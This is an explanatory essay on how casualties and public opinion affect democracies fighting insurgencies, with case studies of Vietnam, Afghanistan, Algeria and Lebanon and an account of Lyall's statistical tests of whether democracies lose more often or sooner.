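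Public opinion influenced US policy in Vietnam, but only late, and it did not lead straight to withdrawal. For *Casualties, Public Opinion, and Presidential Policy During the Vietnam War*, Lorell and Kelley (1985) interviewed 13 senior figures of the period, including McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk. When President Johnson sent large combat forces in 1965, his advisers discussed how many Americans might die and how that would affect public support. These discussions had little or no effect on the pace or style of the buildup. The advisers thought the cause was popular and important enough to keep public support as losses rose, and they never expected losses to rise nearly as high as they did. George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned that support would fall as it had during the Korean War, but his colleagues largely ignored him.

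By 1967, civilians in the Defense Department were increasingly citing casualties as a main reason for falling support. After the Tet offensive, many influential people concluded that Americans would not support the war indefinitely, and Lorell and Kelley judge that falling support became a decisive influence on Johnson's policy. However, their witnesses were speaking in 1982, after the war's outcome was known, and several had reason to wish they had listened to Ball. The Air Force also had an interest in the answer, because it sponsored the study as part of a project to design forces that would keep American casualties low.

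Falling support in 1968 helped stop the escalation, and President Nixon then brought the troops home gradually while the war continued. Engelhardt (1992), in *Democracies, Dictatorships and Counterinsurgency*, points out that the studies showing this decline also show Johnson and Nixon repeatedly rallying the public behind their policies, whether escalation or withdrawal. Mueller also found a large group inclined to follow the president on the war, which gave him room to maneuver, at least in the short run. Nixon won 49 states in 1972 while the war was still going on.

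People who dislike a war also do not always want to leave it. Mueller warned that someone who thinks a war was a mistake may still want to escalate it. In June 2006, when about 60 percent of Americans disapproved of Bush's handling of Iraq, 47 percent wanted the troops home as soon as possible and 50 percent wanted them to stay until the country was stable. A president who looks only at disapproval will overestimate the pressure to withdraw.

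Voters can still punish a leader for the losses. David Karol and Edward Miguel, in *Iraq War Casualties and the 2004 U.S. Presidential Election* (2007), compared Bush's share of each state's vote in 2000 and 2004 and found that he did worse in states with more dead and wounded in Iraq. They estimated that without the roughly 10,000 American casualties up to election day, he would have won nearly 2 percent more of the national vote. Fetzer and colleagues note that the hardest-hit states may have turned against him for other reasons, and that a vote for president reflects much more than the war.

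Even if the estimate is right, Bush still won. In *Iraq the Vote*, Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler find that people's tolerance for casualties depended mainly on whether they expected success, while their choice of candidate depended more on whether they thought invading had been right. This may have helped Bush, because a voter who had lost hope of winning but still believed in the invasion could stay with him. The Republicans lost both houses of Congress in the 2006 election, in which Iraq was a leading issue, but two months later Bush announced that he was sending more than 20,000 additional troops.

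Other democracies show a similar gap. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, found in 2010 that most governments in the coalition in Afghanistan had kept or increased their forces despite public opposition. She attributed this to agreement among the main parties, which left voters who opposed the war with no major party to vote for. If she is right, the political leaders who shape opinion in Berinsky's account also decide whether voters can act on it.

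Opposition at home might also prolong the fighting by giving the insurgents hope. Radha Iyengar and Jonathan Monten tested this idea in a 2008 working paper, *Is There an "Emboldenment" Effect?* They found that after bursts of public statements in the United States criticizing the Iraq war, insurgent attacks rose by 5 to 10 percent in Iraqi provinces with more access to international news, relative to provinces with less.

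This suggests that insurgents do watch for signs of weakening resolve, as Mueller thought Hanoi did. But the effect is fairly small and covers a short period, and insurgents who attack this week may be bringing forward an attack planned for next month. Provinces with better access to news may also differ in other ways that affect the timing of violence. Above all, the study measures attacks, and more attacks don't necessarily bring a withdrawal closer, and may delay it if the occupier responds by sending more troops.

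Heavy losses are also a poor guide to which wars democracies abandoned and which they won. Engelhardt lists 16 counterinsurgency campaigns that five democracies fought after 1945. He reports an average of 14,508 soldiers killed in the failures and 639 in the successes and partial successes. Recalculating from his table gives about 12,700 and 550, which is still a very large gap. Nearly all of it comes from French Indochina, Algeria and Vietnam, which were long wars in which deaths had time to accumulate. In each of the other five failures with a known toll, the democracy lost between 57 and 1,200 soldiers. Britain lost 1,983 in Malaya, where it won, and 57 in Aden, where it withdrew because of what Engelhardt describes as general economic problems.

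Nearly all the research on casualties and opinion comes from democracies, and most of it from one country. Fetzer and colleagues studied nine publics, all with elected governments. This research cannot establish whether answering to voters makes a state less persistent than an autocracy, whose leaders answer to officers and party elites.

### The American withdrawal from Afghanistan

The United States left Afghanistan in 2021, when it was losing very few soldiers. It had invaded in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, to destroy al-Qaeda and remove the Taliban government that sheltered it. The Taliban regrouped as an insurgency, and President Obama responded by raising the American force to about 100,000. American deaths from all causes rose from roughly 155 in 2008 to 315 in 2009 and 500 in 2010, then fell to about 415 in 2011, 310 in 2012, 130 in 2013 and 55 in 2014. From 2015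 to 2020 they stayed between about 10 and 25 a year.

Gallup regularly asked Americans whether sending troops to Afghanistan had been a mistake. In November 2001, only 9 percent said it had.

| | 2010 | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American deaths during the year | about 500 | about 55 | 13 |
| American troops in the country | about 100,000 | about 10,000 by December | 2,500 in January |
| Share calling the war a mistake (Gallup) | about 40% | 49% in February | 47% in July |

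Mueller's curve fits the later part of this record surprisingly well. Total American deaths in Afghanistan rose only from about 2,350 at the end of 2014 to about 2,450 in mid-2021, which by his equation for the Korean War should have lowered support by less than half a percentage point. Opinion was about the same in 2021 as in 2014. If only recent losses mattered, support should have recovered strongly once the deaths nearly stopped, and it didn't. But the public was evenly divided in both years, so opinion cannot explain why the United States stayed in 2014 and left in 2021.

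Two presidents made the decision to leave Afghanistan. In February 2020, the Trump administration signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha, without the Afghan government. The United States promised to remove all its troops by May 1, 2021, and in return the Taliban promised to keep terrorist groups from using Afghan soil against the United States. Trump had cut the force to 2,500 by the time he left office. In April 2021, President Biden announced that the rest would leave by September 11, a date he later moved up to August 31. His senior military commanders later testified that they had favored keeping about 2,500 troops there.

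The Afghan government collapsed faster than Washington had expected. The Taliban took one provincial capital after another in early August and entered Kabul on August 15, the day President Ashraf Ghani fled. The United States and its allies flew more than 120,000 people out of Kabul's airport in about two weeks. On August 26, a suicide bomber from the Islamic State killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport gate. The service members were the first Americans to die in hostile action in Afghanistan since February 2020, and they died because of the withdrawal. The last American plane left on August 30.

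Expected American deaths could have influenced Biden's decision to leave Afghanistan in 2021, even though actual deaths were few. The Taliban had largely stopped attacking American troops after the United States agreed at Doha to withdraw. Biden argued that the attacks would resume if he stayed past the deadline, which would have forced him to send more soldiers. This doesn't explain why Trump negotiated the withdrawal, because American deaths had already been about 25 a year or fewer for five years.

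By then Afghan soldiers and police were doing most of the fighting and suffering most of the deaths. Ghani said in January 2019 that more than 45,000 of them had died since he took office in 2014. American voters hardly reacted to those deaths, much as the publics that Fetzer and colleagues studied reacted less to allies' deaths than to their own. The losses still mattered on the battlefield, and the Afghan army stopped fighting when American support ended.

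Voters didn't put much pressure on Biden to leave Afghanistan either. Both candidates in 2020 had promised to end the war, and most Americans liked the idea, but few treated it as a priority. In a Pew survey at the end of August 2021, 54 percent called the withdrawal the right decision and 42 percent called it wrong. Still, the public gave Biden little credit for leaving. His approval rating in Gallup's polls fell from 49 percent in August to 43 percent in September, after the chaotic evacuation.

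Low stakes explain the decision better. American forces had killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011, and Biden argued that the United States had achieved its original purpose, that the terrorist threat had spread to other countries, and that competition with China mattered more. Almost nobody in Washington still expected to defeat the Taliban. Under the staying rule, an occupier that values winning at 5 and sees a 1 percent chance of winning each year gains 0.05 by staying another year. It would therefore leave even if the yearly cost were only 0.1, a tenth of the cost in the earlier example.

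But the stakes had been low for years. Obama announced in 2014 that he would withdraw nearly all the troops by the end of 2016, then changed his mind as the Taliban advanced. Trump said in 2017 that his first instinct was to pull out, but he sent several thousand more soldiers. Both evidently feared being the president who lost Kabul, a political risk that the simple rule leaves out. Biden was more willing to accept that risk. As vice president in 2009, when far more Americans were dying, he had already argued against sending the reinforcements Obama approved.

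## Why are democracies thought to be worse at fighting insurgents?

Many writers conclude that democracies are worse than other states at fighting insurgents, because public opinion restrains only governments that have to answer to the public. The economist Thomas Schelling said in 1981 that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had been right to call democracies soft and unable to fight wars of national liberation. Engelhardt, who quotes the remark, notes that many analysts of small wars agree with it.

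The claim has three parts. Voters will not accept heavy losses in a war that doesn't threaten them, so the insurgents only need to keep killing soldiers. The public also rejects methods such as torture, mass deportation and the destruction of villages, which proponents of the claim often think are necessary to defeat guerrillas. And a free press reports the losses and the methods to everyone, including the insurgents.

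Bui Tin, a former North Vietnamese officer, told The Wall Street Journal in 1995 that Hanoi's leaders listened to world news every day to follow the American antiwar movement. He said the movement gave them the confidence to hold on after defeats in battle. He was speaking twenty years after the war, as an exile who had broken with the Vietnamese government, so his account is suggestive at best.

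### Merom's trade-off between casualties and brutality

Merom (2003), in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars*, gives the fullest version of the argument. He doubts that insurgents win because they care more. The Kurds and Tibetans suffered more than the Algerians and had at least as much reason to fight, but they failed. Rebels in the ancient world risked extermination, which should have made them very determined, and they usually lost. When the Romans put down the Bar Kokhba revolt in the second century, about half of the Jewish population died, by an estimate Merom calls relatively conservative. He concludes that strong powers used to win because they could be as brutal as they liked, and that modern democracies lose because some of their own citizens stop them.

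These citizens are a minority, mostly from the educated middle class, who know how to get their views into the newspapers and into politics. They gain influence when the army needs many conscripts and reservists, because the war then affects more families and more people see what the army does.

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off Merom has in mind. Suppose an army wants to clear guerrillas out of a district. It can send infantry from house to house and lose 200 soldiers, or it can shell the villages first, losing 50 soldiers and killing 1,000 villagers. The army can win if the public will accept either 200 dead soldiers or 1,000 dead villagers. But if the public won't accept more than 100 dead soldiers or more than 500 dead villagers, the government can't use either method.

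Merom draws the winning combinations as a curve and argues that democracies fall short of it in long wars against insurgents. He partly accounts for the insurgents' motivation, since stronger or more determined insurgents push the curve further out. The shortfall takes time to appear because casualties have to accumulate and news of brutality has to reach home. Governments typically respond to the first complaints about casualties by using more firepower, which leads to moral objections. If they then lie about the war or censor the press, the war starts to look like a threat to democracy, and more people turn against it.

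### France in Algeria

Algeria is a demanding test of this argument because few of the usual explanations for losing apply to France. The Algerian nationalists were divided, the superpowers stayed out of the war, and French governments were fully committed to winning. Algeria had been French for about 130 years and had about a million settlers.

The FLN began its uprising in November 1954, when France had about 57,000 troops in Algeria. French governments at first described the fighting as a police operation against outlaws, but they had to raise the force to about 400,000 by July 1956. To find the men, Prime Minister Guy Mollet, a Socialist, recalled reservists and extended conscripts' service from 18 to 27 months.

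In September 1955, about 400 reservists refused to board a train at the Gare de Lyon in Paris, and from April to June 1956 the call-ups led to 77 street protests around the country. But the protests soon faded, and few soldiers deserted. The army also kept most conscripts out of the worst fighting. About 90 percent of its soldiers in Algeria manned fixed positions, while a small force of mostly paratroopers and Foreign Legionnaires carried out the dangerous offensives. In an April 1956 poll, 63 percent of French respondents named Algeria as the country's most important problem, but only 12 percent named it as their own family's.

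In January 1957, the minister in charge of Algeria gave General Massu full powers in Algiers, where the FLN was waging a terrorist campaign. Massu's paratroopers broke a general strike within a month. Later that year they captured the FLN's commander in the city, Yacef Saadi.

Before the Battle of Algiers, the French government had known for years that its forces in Algeria used torture. In March 1955, a colonial official named Roger Wuillaume had confirmed it in a confidential report and recommended that the state authorize it under controlled conditions. Journalists had written about it too. The torture by Massu's men during the battle attracted much more attention, partly because French readers could easily identify with some of the victims. Maurice Audin, a mathematician of European descent, disappeared after the army arrested him. Ali Boumendjel, an Algerian lawyer with a French law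 degree, died in detention, supposedly by suicide.

Reservists also brought home their own accounts of the war. A group of Catholics published 71 letters in which soldiers described what they had seen. In 1960, a Catholic magazine asked veterans about their worst memory of the war. Of the 607 who replied, 21 percent named torture or other French excesses, about as many as named the death of comrades. These men chose to reply and most were practicing Catholics, so they may not represent the whole army.

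The French government tried censorship, as Merom's argument predicts. In 1958 it seized *La Question*, a book in which the journalist Henri Alleg described how French soldiers had tortured him. Two years later, 121 writers, artists and academics signed a manifesto defending the right to refuse to fight in Algeria.

Meanwhile, the army went on winning. By 1958, it had built fences and minefields along the borders with Tunisia and Morocco, which cut the guerrillas off from most of their supplies. Its offensives in 1959 broke up many of their remaining units. In 1960, Ferhat Abbas, the head of the FLN's government in exile, warned his colleagues that the fighters inside Algeria could not last long without fresh troops, weapons and money.

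But France was already moving towards withdrawal. In May 1958, settlers and army officers who feared that Paris would abandon Algeria rebelled, and the crisis brought Charles de Gaulle back to power. He offered Algeria self-determination in 1959, and voters approved the policy by about three to one in January 1961. That April he withstood an attempted coup by four generals. France signed a ceasefire with the FLN in March 1962, and Algeria became independent in July.

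These events support Merom's claim about brutality much better than his claim about casualties. Between 25,000 and 30,000 French soldiers died in eight years, but Merom himself observes that the French debate never really focused on these losses. That may be because the government had been so careful about whom it put at risk. This care suggests that French leaders feared the voters' reaction, but it is not evidence of how voters would have reacted.

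It is also unclear how much the outrage over torture contributed to the withdrawal. The Battle of Algiers took place five years before independence, and the most dramatic domestic revolts of the war came from people who wanted to keep Algeria. In April 1961, de Gaulle gave a different reason for leaving, saying that "decolonization is in our interest and therefore our policy." Raymond Aron, a leading conservative intellectual, had argued in 1957 that holding on to Algeria was doing France more harm than good.

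Merom doesn't think money decided the outcome in Algeria, because French spending there peaked at only 2.8 percent of GDP and the economy was booming. But a government can decide that a war isn't worth the money even when it can easily afford it. In a blog review also titled *How Democracies Lose Small Wars*, John Q (2004) objects that Merom, like realist theorists of international relations, still treats the state as the embodiment of the nation. If Aron was right about France's interests, the opponents of the war were helping to correct a mistake.

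### Israel in Lebanon

Casualties played a larger part in Merom's other main case, Israel's war in Lebanon. Israel invaded in June 1982 to drive out the Palestine Liberation Organization, which left Beirut that August. In September, Israeli troops surrounded the Palestinian refugee camps of Sabra and Shatila, and Lebanese Christian militiamen allied with Israel massacred hundreds of people there, or several thousand by some estimates. A week later, a crowd that organizers put at 400,000, about a tenth of Israel's population, demonstrated in Tel Aviv.

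The government had to appoint a commission of inquiry, which found that Defense Minister Ariel Sharon bore personal responsibility for ignoring the danger of a massacre. He gave up the defense ministry in February 1983. More than 600 Israelis had died by the time Israel pulled back most of its forces in 1985, and Israelis argued about the war's casualties as well as its morality.

The speed of the reaction to the massacre fits Merom's argument well, but later events fit it less clearly. Israel kept a strip of southern Lebanon and fought Hezbollah, a Shiite militant group, there for another fifteen years. It left in May 2000, after a long campaign for withdrawal in which soldiers' mothers were prominent. If voters brought about that withdrawal, it took them much longer than it had with Sharon.

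### Caverley's explanation: firepower at a discount

Merom's argument doesn't explain why democratic leaders haven't learned to stay out of these wars if democracies can't bear the burdens of fighting them. Caverley (2010), in *The Myth of Military Myopia*, answers that a war may benefit the average voter even when it is bad for the country as a whole.

He argues that middle-income voters want the army to use expensive equipment in place of soldiers wherever it can, because richer people pay for most of the equipment. In 2005, the richest fifth of Americans paid 69 percent of federal taxes and the middle fifth paid 9 percent. The middle fifth therefore pays less than half of an equal share for aircraft and artillery shells, while conscription takes its sons along with everyone else's.

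This works well enough against another regular army but badly against insurgents. Counterinsurgents need soldiers on the ground to protect villagers and win their cooperation, and heavy firepower tends to drive villagers away. Caverley cites a rule of thumb of 20 personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants, or 40,000 for a region of two million.

Caverley argues that a voter may prefer the less effective method because richer taxpayers pay for most of it. Suppose, for illustration, that winning is worth 20 to her. A war fought mainly with infantry has a 40 percent chance of success and costs her 10, so she expects to lose 2 (8 minus 10). A war fought mainly with firepower has only a 20 percent chance but costs her 3, so she expects to gain 1 (4 minus 3). She therefore supports the firepower war and opposes the infantry war, even though infantry is twice as likely to win. If she had to pay a full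 share of the firepower, say 7, she would expect to lose 3 and would oppose both. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else pays part of the cost.

His evidence comes from Vietnam. In a June 1965 poll, 58 percent of Americans favored continuing to bomb North Vietnam, although about 80 percent doubted or weren't sure that airpower alone could stop the North from sending troops south. Only 23 percent wanted to carry the ground war into the North. In 1967, 31 percent of respondents said casualties or killing troubled them most about the war, compared with 7 percent who mentioned its rising cost.

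President Johnson's government made the same choice with little faith in it. Johnson told a senator in March 1965 that airplanes "ain't worth a damn" in such a war, but the bombing went on for years. McNamara, his defense secretary, described American strategy as "expensive in dollars, but cheap in life." Officials set daily quotas for air strikes, and General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, complained about McNamara's interest in whether his forces met them.

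The evidence that income shaped people's views is weaker. Richer respondents were more likely to keep opposing a tax increase to pay for the war, as the theory predicts, and poorer ones were more in favor of replacing the draft and its deferments with a lottery. But both estimates are only about twice their standard errors, so the relationship could be quite weak. Caverley also acknowledges that wealth, education and geography influence how an army fights and tend to accompany democracy. A detailed study of one war can't separate their effects from democracy's. The Soviet army relied heavily on aircraft and armor in Afghanistan, though its government didn't depend on the average voter.

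Merom and Caverley both blame voters, but they disagree about which ones and about what wins these wars. Merom argues that an educated minority won't tolerate the violence needed to win, and forces the state to give up. Caverley argues that the average voter is content with the violence, and that the state loses because it uses too much firepower and too few soldiers. Merom's theory fits Algiers better, and Caverley's fits the first years of the American war in Vietnam, when bombing was popular.

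Both accounts could apply to the same war at different times. Voters may support a war while it is cheap, and the educated opposition may grow as firepower fails to defeat the insurgents and reports of civilian deaths come in. Israel's war in southern Lebanon is one of Merom's main cases. Caverley's later book also uses it, as an example of a war fought with too much equipment, according to a roundtable at ISSF, an online forum for security studies.

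Caverley's theory has the advantage of explaining why democracies keep starting such wars. Caverley reports in *Democratic Militarism* that democracies took part in less than 15 percent of new military interventions from 1960 to 1989, but in 43 percent (30 of 69) from 2000 to 2009. Some of that rise reflects the larger number of democracies after the Cold War.

### Was it the voters or the army?

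Another school says that the American army fought badly in Vietnam because of how it preferred to fight. Robert Komer, Johnson's main adviser on counterinsurgency, argued in 1973 that letting the military do as it liked had been a mistake. The historian Andrew Krepinevich made the case at length in *The Army and Vietnam* (1986), and John Nagl, an army officer, later blamed "the triumph of the institutional culture." In their view, the army had prepared for a conventional war against the Soviet Union and treated Vietnam as a smaller version of that war, hunting enemy units and neglecting the villages.

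The US Marines' approach in Vietnam lends some support to this view. They placed small squads in villages to live and patrol with the local militia, which was close to what counterinsurgency experts recommended. The Marines answered to the same president and voters as the army, so the difference in approach presumably came from the services themselves. Still, the program involved only a few thousand men.

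Caverley has good evidence that civilians pushed for the bombing, and he shows that they knew its limits. Responsibility for the ground war is harder to assign because the army and the politicians largely wanted the same thing. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Rotary Club that American policy was to spend money and firepower instead of manpower. Caverley could read that policy as a concession to voters, while Krepinevich could read it as what the army would have done anyway.

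### Democracies in wars between states

Democracies seem to do very well in wars against other states, which one might not expect if voters make a state weak in war. Caverley cites an estimate by the political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam that democracies win as many as 93 percent of major, mostly conventional wars. Reiter and Stam argue that democratic leaders choose their wars carefully because they may lose their jobs if they lose a war, and that soldiers in democracies fight better.

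Caverley compares the two kinds of war, using one dataset for major wars, which are mostly conventional, and Lyall and Wilson's data for wars against insurgents abroad:

| Share of wars won | Major wars, 1816–1990 | Wars against insurgents abroad, 1808–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 62% | 47% |
| Non-democracies | 40% | 58% |

Democracies do better than other states in the first column and worse in the second, as the pessimists would expect. But Caverley finds that democracies were no more likely than other states to lose to insurgents. They were more likely to draw, though his estimate is so imprecise that the real difference could be anywhere from slight to very large. The figures also don't account for differences between the wars, such as how strong the insurgents were.

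Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, doubts that democracies have an advantage even in wars between states. In his recount of the cases, democracies won 23 of 28, or 82 percent, excluding three draws. Many of these wins are weak evidence of a democratic advantage, because the democracy either was far stronger to begin with or had a more powerful autocratic ally.

The Second World War is his best example. In the usual data, it counts as a single democratic victory, but Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands lost badly to Germany in 1940, although their combined strength was slightly greater than Germany's. The Soviet Union then did most of the fighting that defeated Germany in Europe.

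With so few wars, these judgments make a big difference. If five of the 23 wins were really losses, the rate would fall from 82 to 64 percent. Desch concludes that regime type hardly matters for who wins, and he explicitly applies this to the pessimists' view as well. He points to relative power, nationalism and unequal stakes as better explanations.

If democracies do excel in wars against other states, something about insurgencies must take that advantage away. Merom would answer that these wars rarely threaten the nation's survival, so citizens feel free to object. If Desch is right to doubt the advantage, there may be none to lose, and the simplest guess is that regime type makes little difference in either kind of war.

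### The trouble with studying only defeats

Merom chose his two main cases because the democracy lost in each, and he more briefly discusses a third democratic defeat, Vietnam. He wanted to trace how domestic opposition undermines a war, and he says he was not testing whether democracies lose more often than other states. The cases suit that purpose. But he also concludes that other states "are not prone to lose small wars," and three democratic defeats can't support that comparison.

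Suppose that democracies and autocracies each fight 20 insurgencies and each lose eight. A researcher who studies only the eight democratic defeats may find angry voters, critical newspapers and protests in all of them, and could conclude that democracy was the problem. The 12 democratic victories, which he didn't study, might have involved just as many protests.

Britain's record shows what such a study can miss. In Malaya, Britain used conscripts, forcibly resettled about half a million people, and won. In Kenya in the 1950s, it hanged more than 1,000 people and held tens of thousands in detention camps while putting down the Mau Mau rebellion. Reports of abuse reached Parliament and caused a scandal, but by then the army had defeated the rebels. British voters and newspapers had the same power to object as French voters and newspapers had during the war in Algeria.

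Autocratic defeats raise the opposite problem. Merom accepts that nondemocratic states sometimes lose, but he attributes this mostly to the balance of power. That explanation is hard to believe for the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan, because the Soviet Union was vastly stronger than its opponents. Portugal was a dictatorship with censored newspapers when it fought in Africa, and its war ended after its officers overthrew the government in 1974.

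## What did Lyall test, and what did he find?

Lyall, then a political scientist at Yale, objected that most earlier research looked only at democracies and ignored other differences between the wars that democracies and autocracies fight. He therefore tested whether democracies lost more often or sooner than other states, using the 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 that he had compiled with Wilson.

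### The risk of defeat

The quantity he wanted to estimate is the attributable risk, a measure that epidemiologists also use to compare, say, smokers with nonsmokers:

attributable risk = Pr(defeat given democracy) − Pr(defeat given non-democracy)

If democracies lost 40 percent of their wars against insurgents and other states lost 30 percent, the difference would be 10 percentage points. A positive difference would support the pessimists, a negative one would mean democracies do better, and zero would mean regime type has no effect.

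The difference measures the effect of democracy only if the two groups of wars are otherwise alike. Ideally, researchers would run the Algerian war twice, once with France as a democracy and once with France as a dictatorship. Since they can't, they have to compare France's war with one fought by a dictatorship elsewhere. That state may be poorer than France, it may be fighting at home, or its opponents may be getting fewer weapons from abroad. Any of these differences could change the result regardless of regime, so a fair comparison has to hold them fixed.

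### Why a simple comparison misleads

A confounder here is a factor that is correlated with regime type and also affects who wins. Lyall's main example is occupation. After 1945, democracies were external occupiers in 19 of their 35 wars against insurgents (54 percent), while other states were occupiers in 14 of their 100 wars.

He attributes this contrast partly to state capacity, roughly a government's ability to police and administer its own territory. A government with little capacity may be unable to stop a small rebellion at home from growing into a war. Democracies tended to have more capacity, and they typically fought insurgents abroad, in wars they could have stayed out of.

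Suppose occupiers lost 60 percent of their wars and everyone else lost 30 percent, whether or not they were democracies. These loss rates are invented, but the numbers of wars are the real post-1945 counts.

| | Democracies | Non-democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Wars as an occupier | 19 | 14 |
| Defeats at an invented rate of 60% | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| Other wars | 16 | 86 |
| Defeats at an invented rate of 30% | 4.8 | 25.8 |
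| Share of all wars lost | 46% | 34% |

Democracies would lose 12 percentage points more often in this example, even though regime type has no effect. They lose as often as other states when both are occupiers, and also when both fight at home. A researcher who knew only the totals might still blame voters or the press for the gap. If democracies had been occupiers in 14 percent of their wars, as the other states were, they would also have lost 34 percent.

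Confounding can also make democracies look better at fighting insurgents. The political scientist Yuri Zhukov studied about 200 insurgencies since 1804 and found that democracies did better than other states before he accounted for other differences. But democracies also tended to be richer and more powerful, and he concluded that wealth and power explained their advantage better than their political system did.

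### Regressions with six measures of democracy

One way to hold other factors fixed is a regression, which estimates how the chance of defeat changes with each factor while the others stay the same. For an outcome with two possible values, such as defeat or no defeat, a common form is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × democracy + c × occupier + …

where p is the probability of defeat. Democracy is 1 for a democracy and 0 for any other state, occupier works the same way, and the dots stand for further factors. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of defeat, which keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1.

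In the invented example above, a is −0.85, which corresponds to a 30 percent chance of defeat for a non-democracy fighting at home. c is 1.25, which raises the chance to 60 percent for an occupier. b is zero because democracy adds nothing once the equation includes occupation. The regression would therefore correctly show that democracy has no effect, even though the totals differ by 12 points.

If b were 0.25 instead, democracy would raise the chance of defeat at home from 30 percent to about 35.5 percent, an attributable risk of 5.5 points. Clarify, a program that Lyall cites, does this kind of conversion many times with slightly different coefficients to show how uncertain the result is.

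The estimate of b may depend on how one measures democracy. The 21-point Polity score keeps the most detail, but an ordinary regression on it assumes that every step matters equally. A move from −10 to −9, between two harsh dictatorships, then counts as much as a move from 5 to 6. A yes-or-no measure avoids that assumption, but it needs a cutoff, and states just above and just below it may differ very little. France's Polity score fell sharply after de Gaulle took power in 1958, during the Algerian war, although France went on holding free elections.

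Lyall ran the regressions with six measures of democracy so that his conclusion would not depend on any one of them. Democracy mostly had no statistically significant relationship with defeat. A result is usually considered significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time. The exception was the Polity score, which was significant in two of the models.

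The two exceptions are weak evidence that democracies are bad at this kind of war, because the effect depends on the choice of measure and controls. If democracy had no effect and the six measures were independent, there would be about a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one would look significant. The measures overlap heavily because they are all meant to capture the same thing, so the true chance of a false alarm is lower. The Polity score may also have picked up a small effect that the cruder measures missed.

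### Matching similar wars

A regression can also hide the fact that some wars fought by one type of regime have no counterpart among those fought by the other. If a rich democracy sends a heavily motorized army to another continent, and no autocracy in the data ever fought a war like that, nobody has observed how often autocracies lose one. The regression will still produce an estimate by extending a pattern from very different wars, such as those of poor dictatorships fighting rebels a few hundred miles from the capital. That estimate is only as good as the assumption that the pattern carries over. The political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng, whom Lyall cites, warned in 2006 about conclusions that rest on such remote comparisons.

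Matching deals with the problem by comparing only wars that resemble each other. For each war a democracy fought, the researcher looks for one a non-democracy fought under similar conditions, and drops wars with no good counterpart. He then compares the outcomes in the two groups.

The American war in Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, for example, would make a reasonable pair. Both powers were occupiers with highly motorized armies, and in both wars the insurgents had sanctuaries across a border and weapons from a rival superpower. Both powers lost, so the pair adds nothing to the estimated effect of democracy. Someone studying Vietnam alone might have attributed the defeat to American voters. The two wars also differed in many ways, and one pair proves very little. Matching averages over many pairs, which gives the peculiarities of each war some chance of canceling out.

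Finding close matches gets harder as the number of factors grows, because few wars match on wealth, terrain, army and opponent all at once. Researchers often combine the factors into a single score, the estimated probability that a state in those circumstances is a democracy. They pair wars fought by democracies with wars fought by non-democracies that have similar scores, then check whether the two groups are alike on each factor.

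The region of common support is the range of conditions in which both kinds of state appear, and it can be narrow. After 1945, 19 wars had a democratic occupier and only 14 had a non-democratic one. If each war could be matched only once, at least five of the wars with democratic occupiers would have no counterpart from the same period. The researcher would then have to reuse some of the 14, use earlier wars, accept looser matches or drop the unmatched wars. Among wars at home, the imbalance is reversed, with 16 democratic cases and 86 non-democratic ones, so most of the non-democratic cases would have no democratic partner and would drop out.

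Dropping cases limits the result to the kinds of war that both democracies and other states fight. That limit is acceptable here, because a finding about the poorest dictatorships' wars at home would do little to explain why France left Algeria.

Lyall matched 84 democracies with similar non-democracies, counting a country once for each war, so France, for example, appears more than once. In 2007, Daniel Ho, Kosuke Imai, King and Elizabeth Stuart recommended matching first and then running a regression on the matched cases, because the regression can correct for small remaining differences and its exact form matters less once the groups are similar. Lyall cites their article and their matching software.

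In the matched data, he again found no significant relationship between democracy and defeat. The 95 percent confidence intervals, which give the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data, included zero, meaning no effect.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the 84 democracies had lost 34 of their wars and 84 matched non-democracies had lost 29. Democracies would have lost 6 percentage points more often. But with groups of this size, the interval would run from about 9 points less often to about 21 points more often, even if the matching were perfect, so the five additional defeats could easily be luck.

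### Did democracies give up sooner?

Democracies might lose no more often than other states but still lose faster, as we would expect if their voters tire of casualties. An autocracy might fight five years longer before making the same concessions.

The averages seem to support this. Among the matched wars that ended in defeat, democracies lost after an average of 51.5 months, compared with 85 months for other states. The gap was wider after 1945, when the averages were 55 and 121 months. Both gaps are statistically significant.

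Yet Lyall concludes that democracy has no relationship with duration either, because the gaps disappear in hazard models that control for other factors. The hazard of defeat is the chance that a state loses in a given month, provided that the war is still going on. If that chance were the same every month and every war ended in defeat, an average of 85 months would mean a hazard of about 1.2 percent a month, and an average of 51.5 months would mean about 1.9 percent. Democracies would then be losing at roughly 1.65 times the rate of other states. A typical hazard model has the form

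h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b × democracy + c × occupier + …)

where h₀(t) is the hazard in month t for a non-democracy with zeros on all the other factors. If b is zero, exp(b) is 1, and a democracy is no more likely to lose in any given month than another state in the same position. With the controls in place, Lyall could no longer detect a difference between democracies and other states.

The simple averages mislead in part because they leave out every war that the state did not lose. Suppose a democracy fights ten insurgencies, loses two after a year each, and wins the other eight after 20 years each. Its average time to defeat is one year, which looks like a lack of patience even though it fought most of its wars for two decades. A hazard model can also use the eight long wars, by counting the months in which the state could have lost but didn't.

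Democracies and other states may also have lost different kinds of war. Matching makes the 84 democracies similar to their counterparts as a group, but it doesn't guarantee that the two groups lost similar wars. Suppose that, regardless of regime, occupiers who lose do so after 40 months on average, because they can go home, and states fighting on their own soil lose after 100. If occupiers suffered 80 percent of the democratic defeats and 25 percent of the others, democracies would lose after 52 months on average and other states after 85, almost exactly the gap that Lyall reports. These inputs are invented, and occupation alone produces so large a gap only when the mix is very uneven, so several differences between the wars probably contributed.

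In the raw averages, democracies that lost had still fought for a shorter time than autocracies that lost. An insurgent leader with no other information might reasonably expect a democratic opponent that is going to lose to do so sooner. But if the war is shorter because the opponent is an occupier, he should expect much the same from an autocracy that invades his country.

### What did predict defeat

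In Lyall's analysis, states did lose more often when they were external occupiers, when their armies were more mechanized, and when the insurgents had outside support. An occupier can leave, soldiers in vehicles have less contact with the local population, and foreign backers can supply weapons or a refuge.

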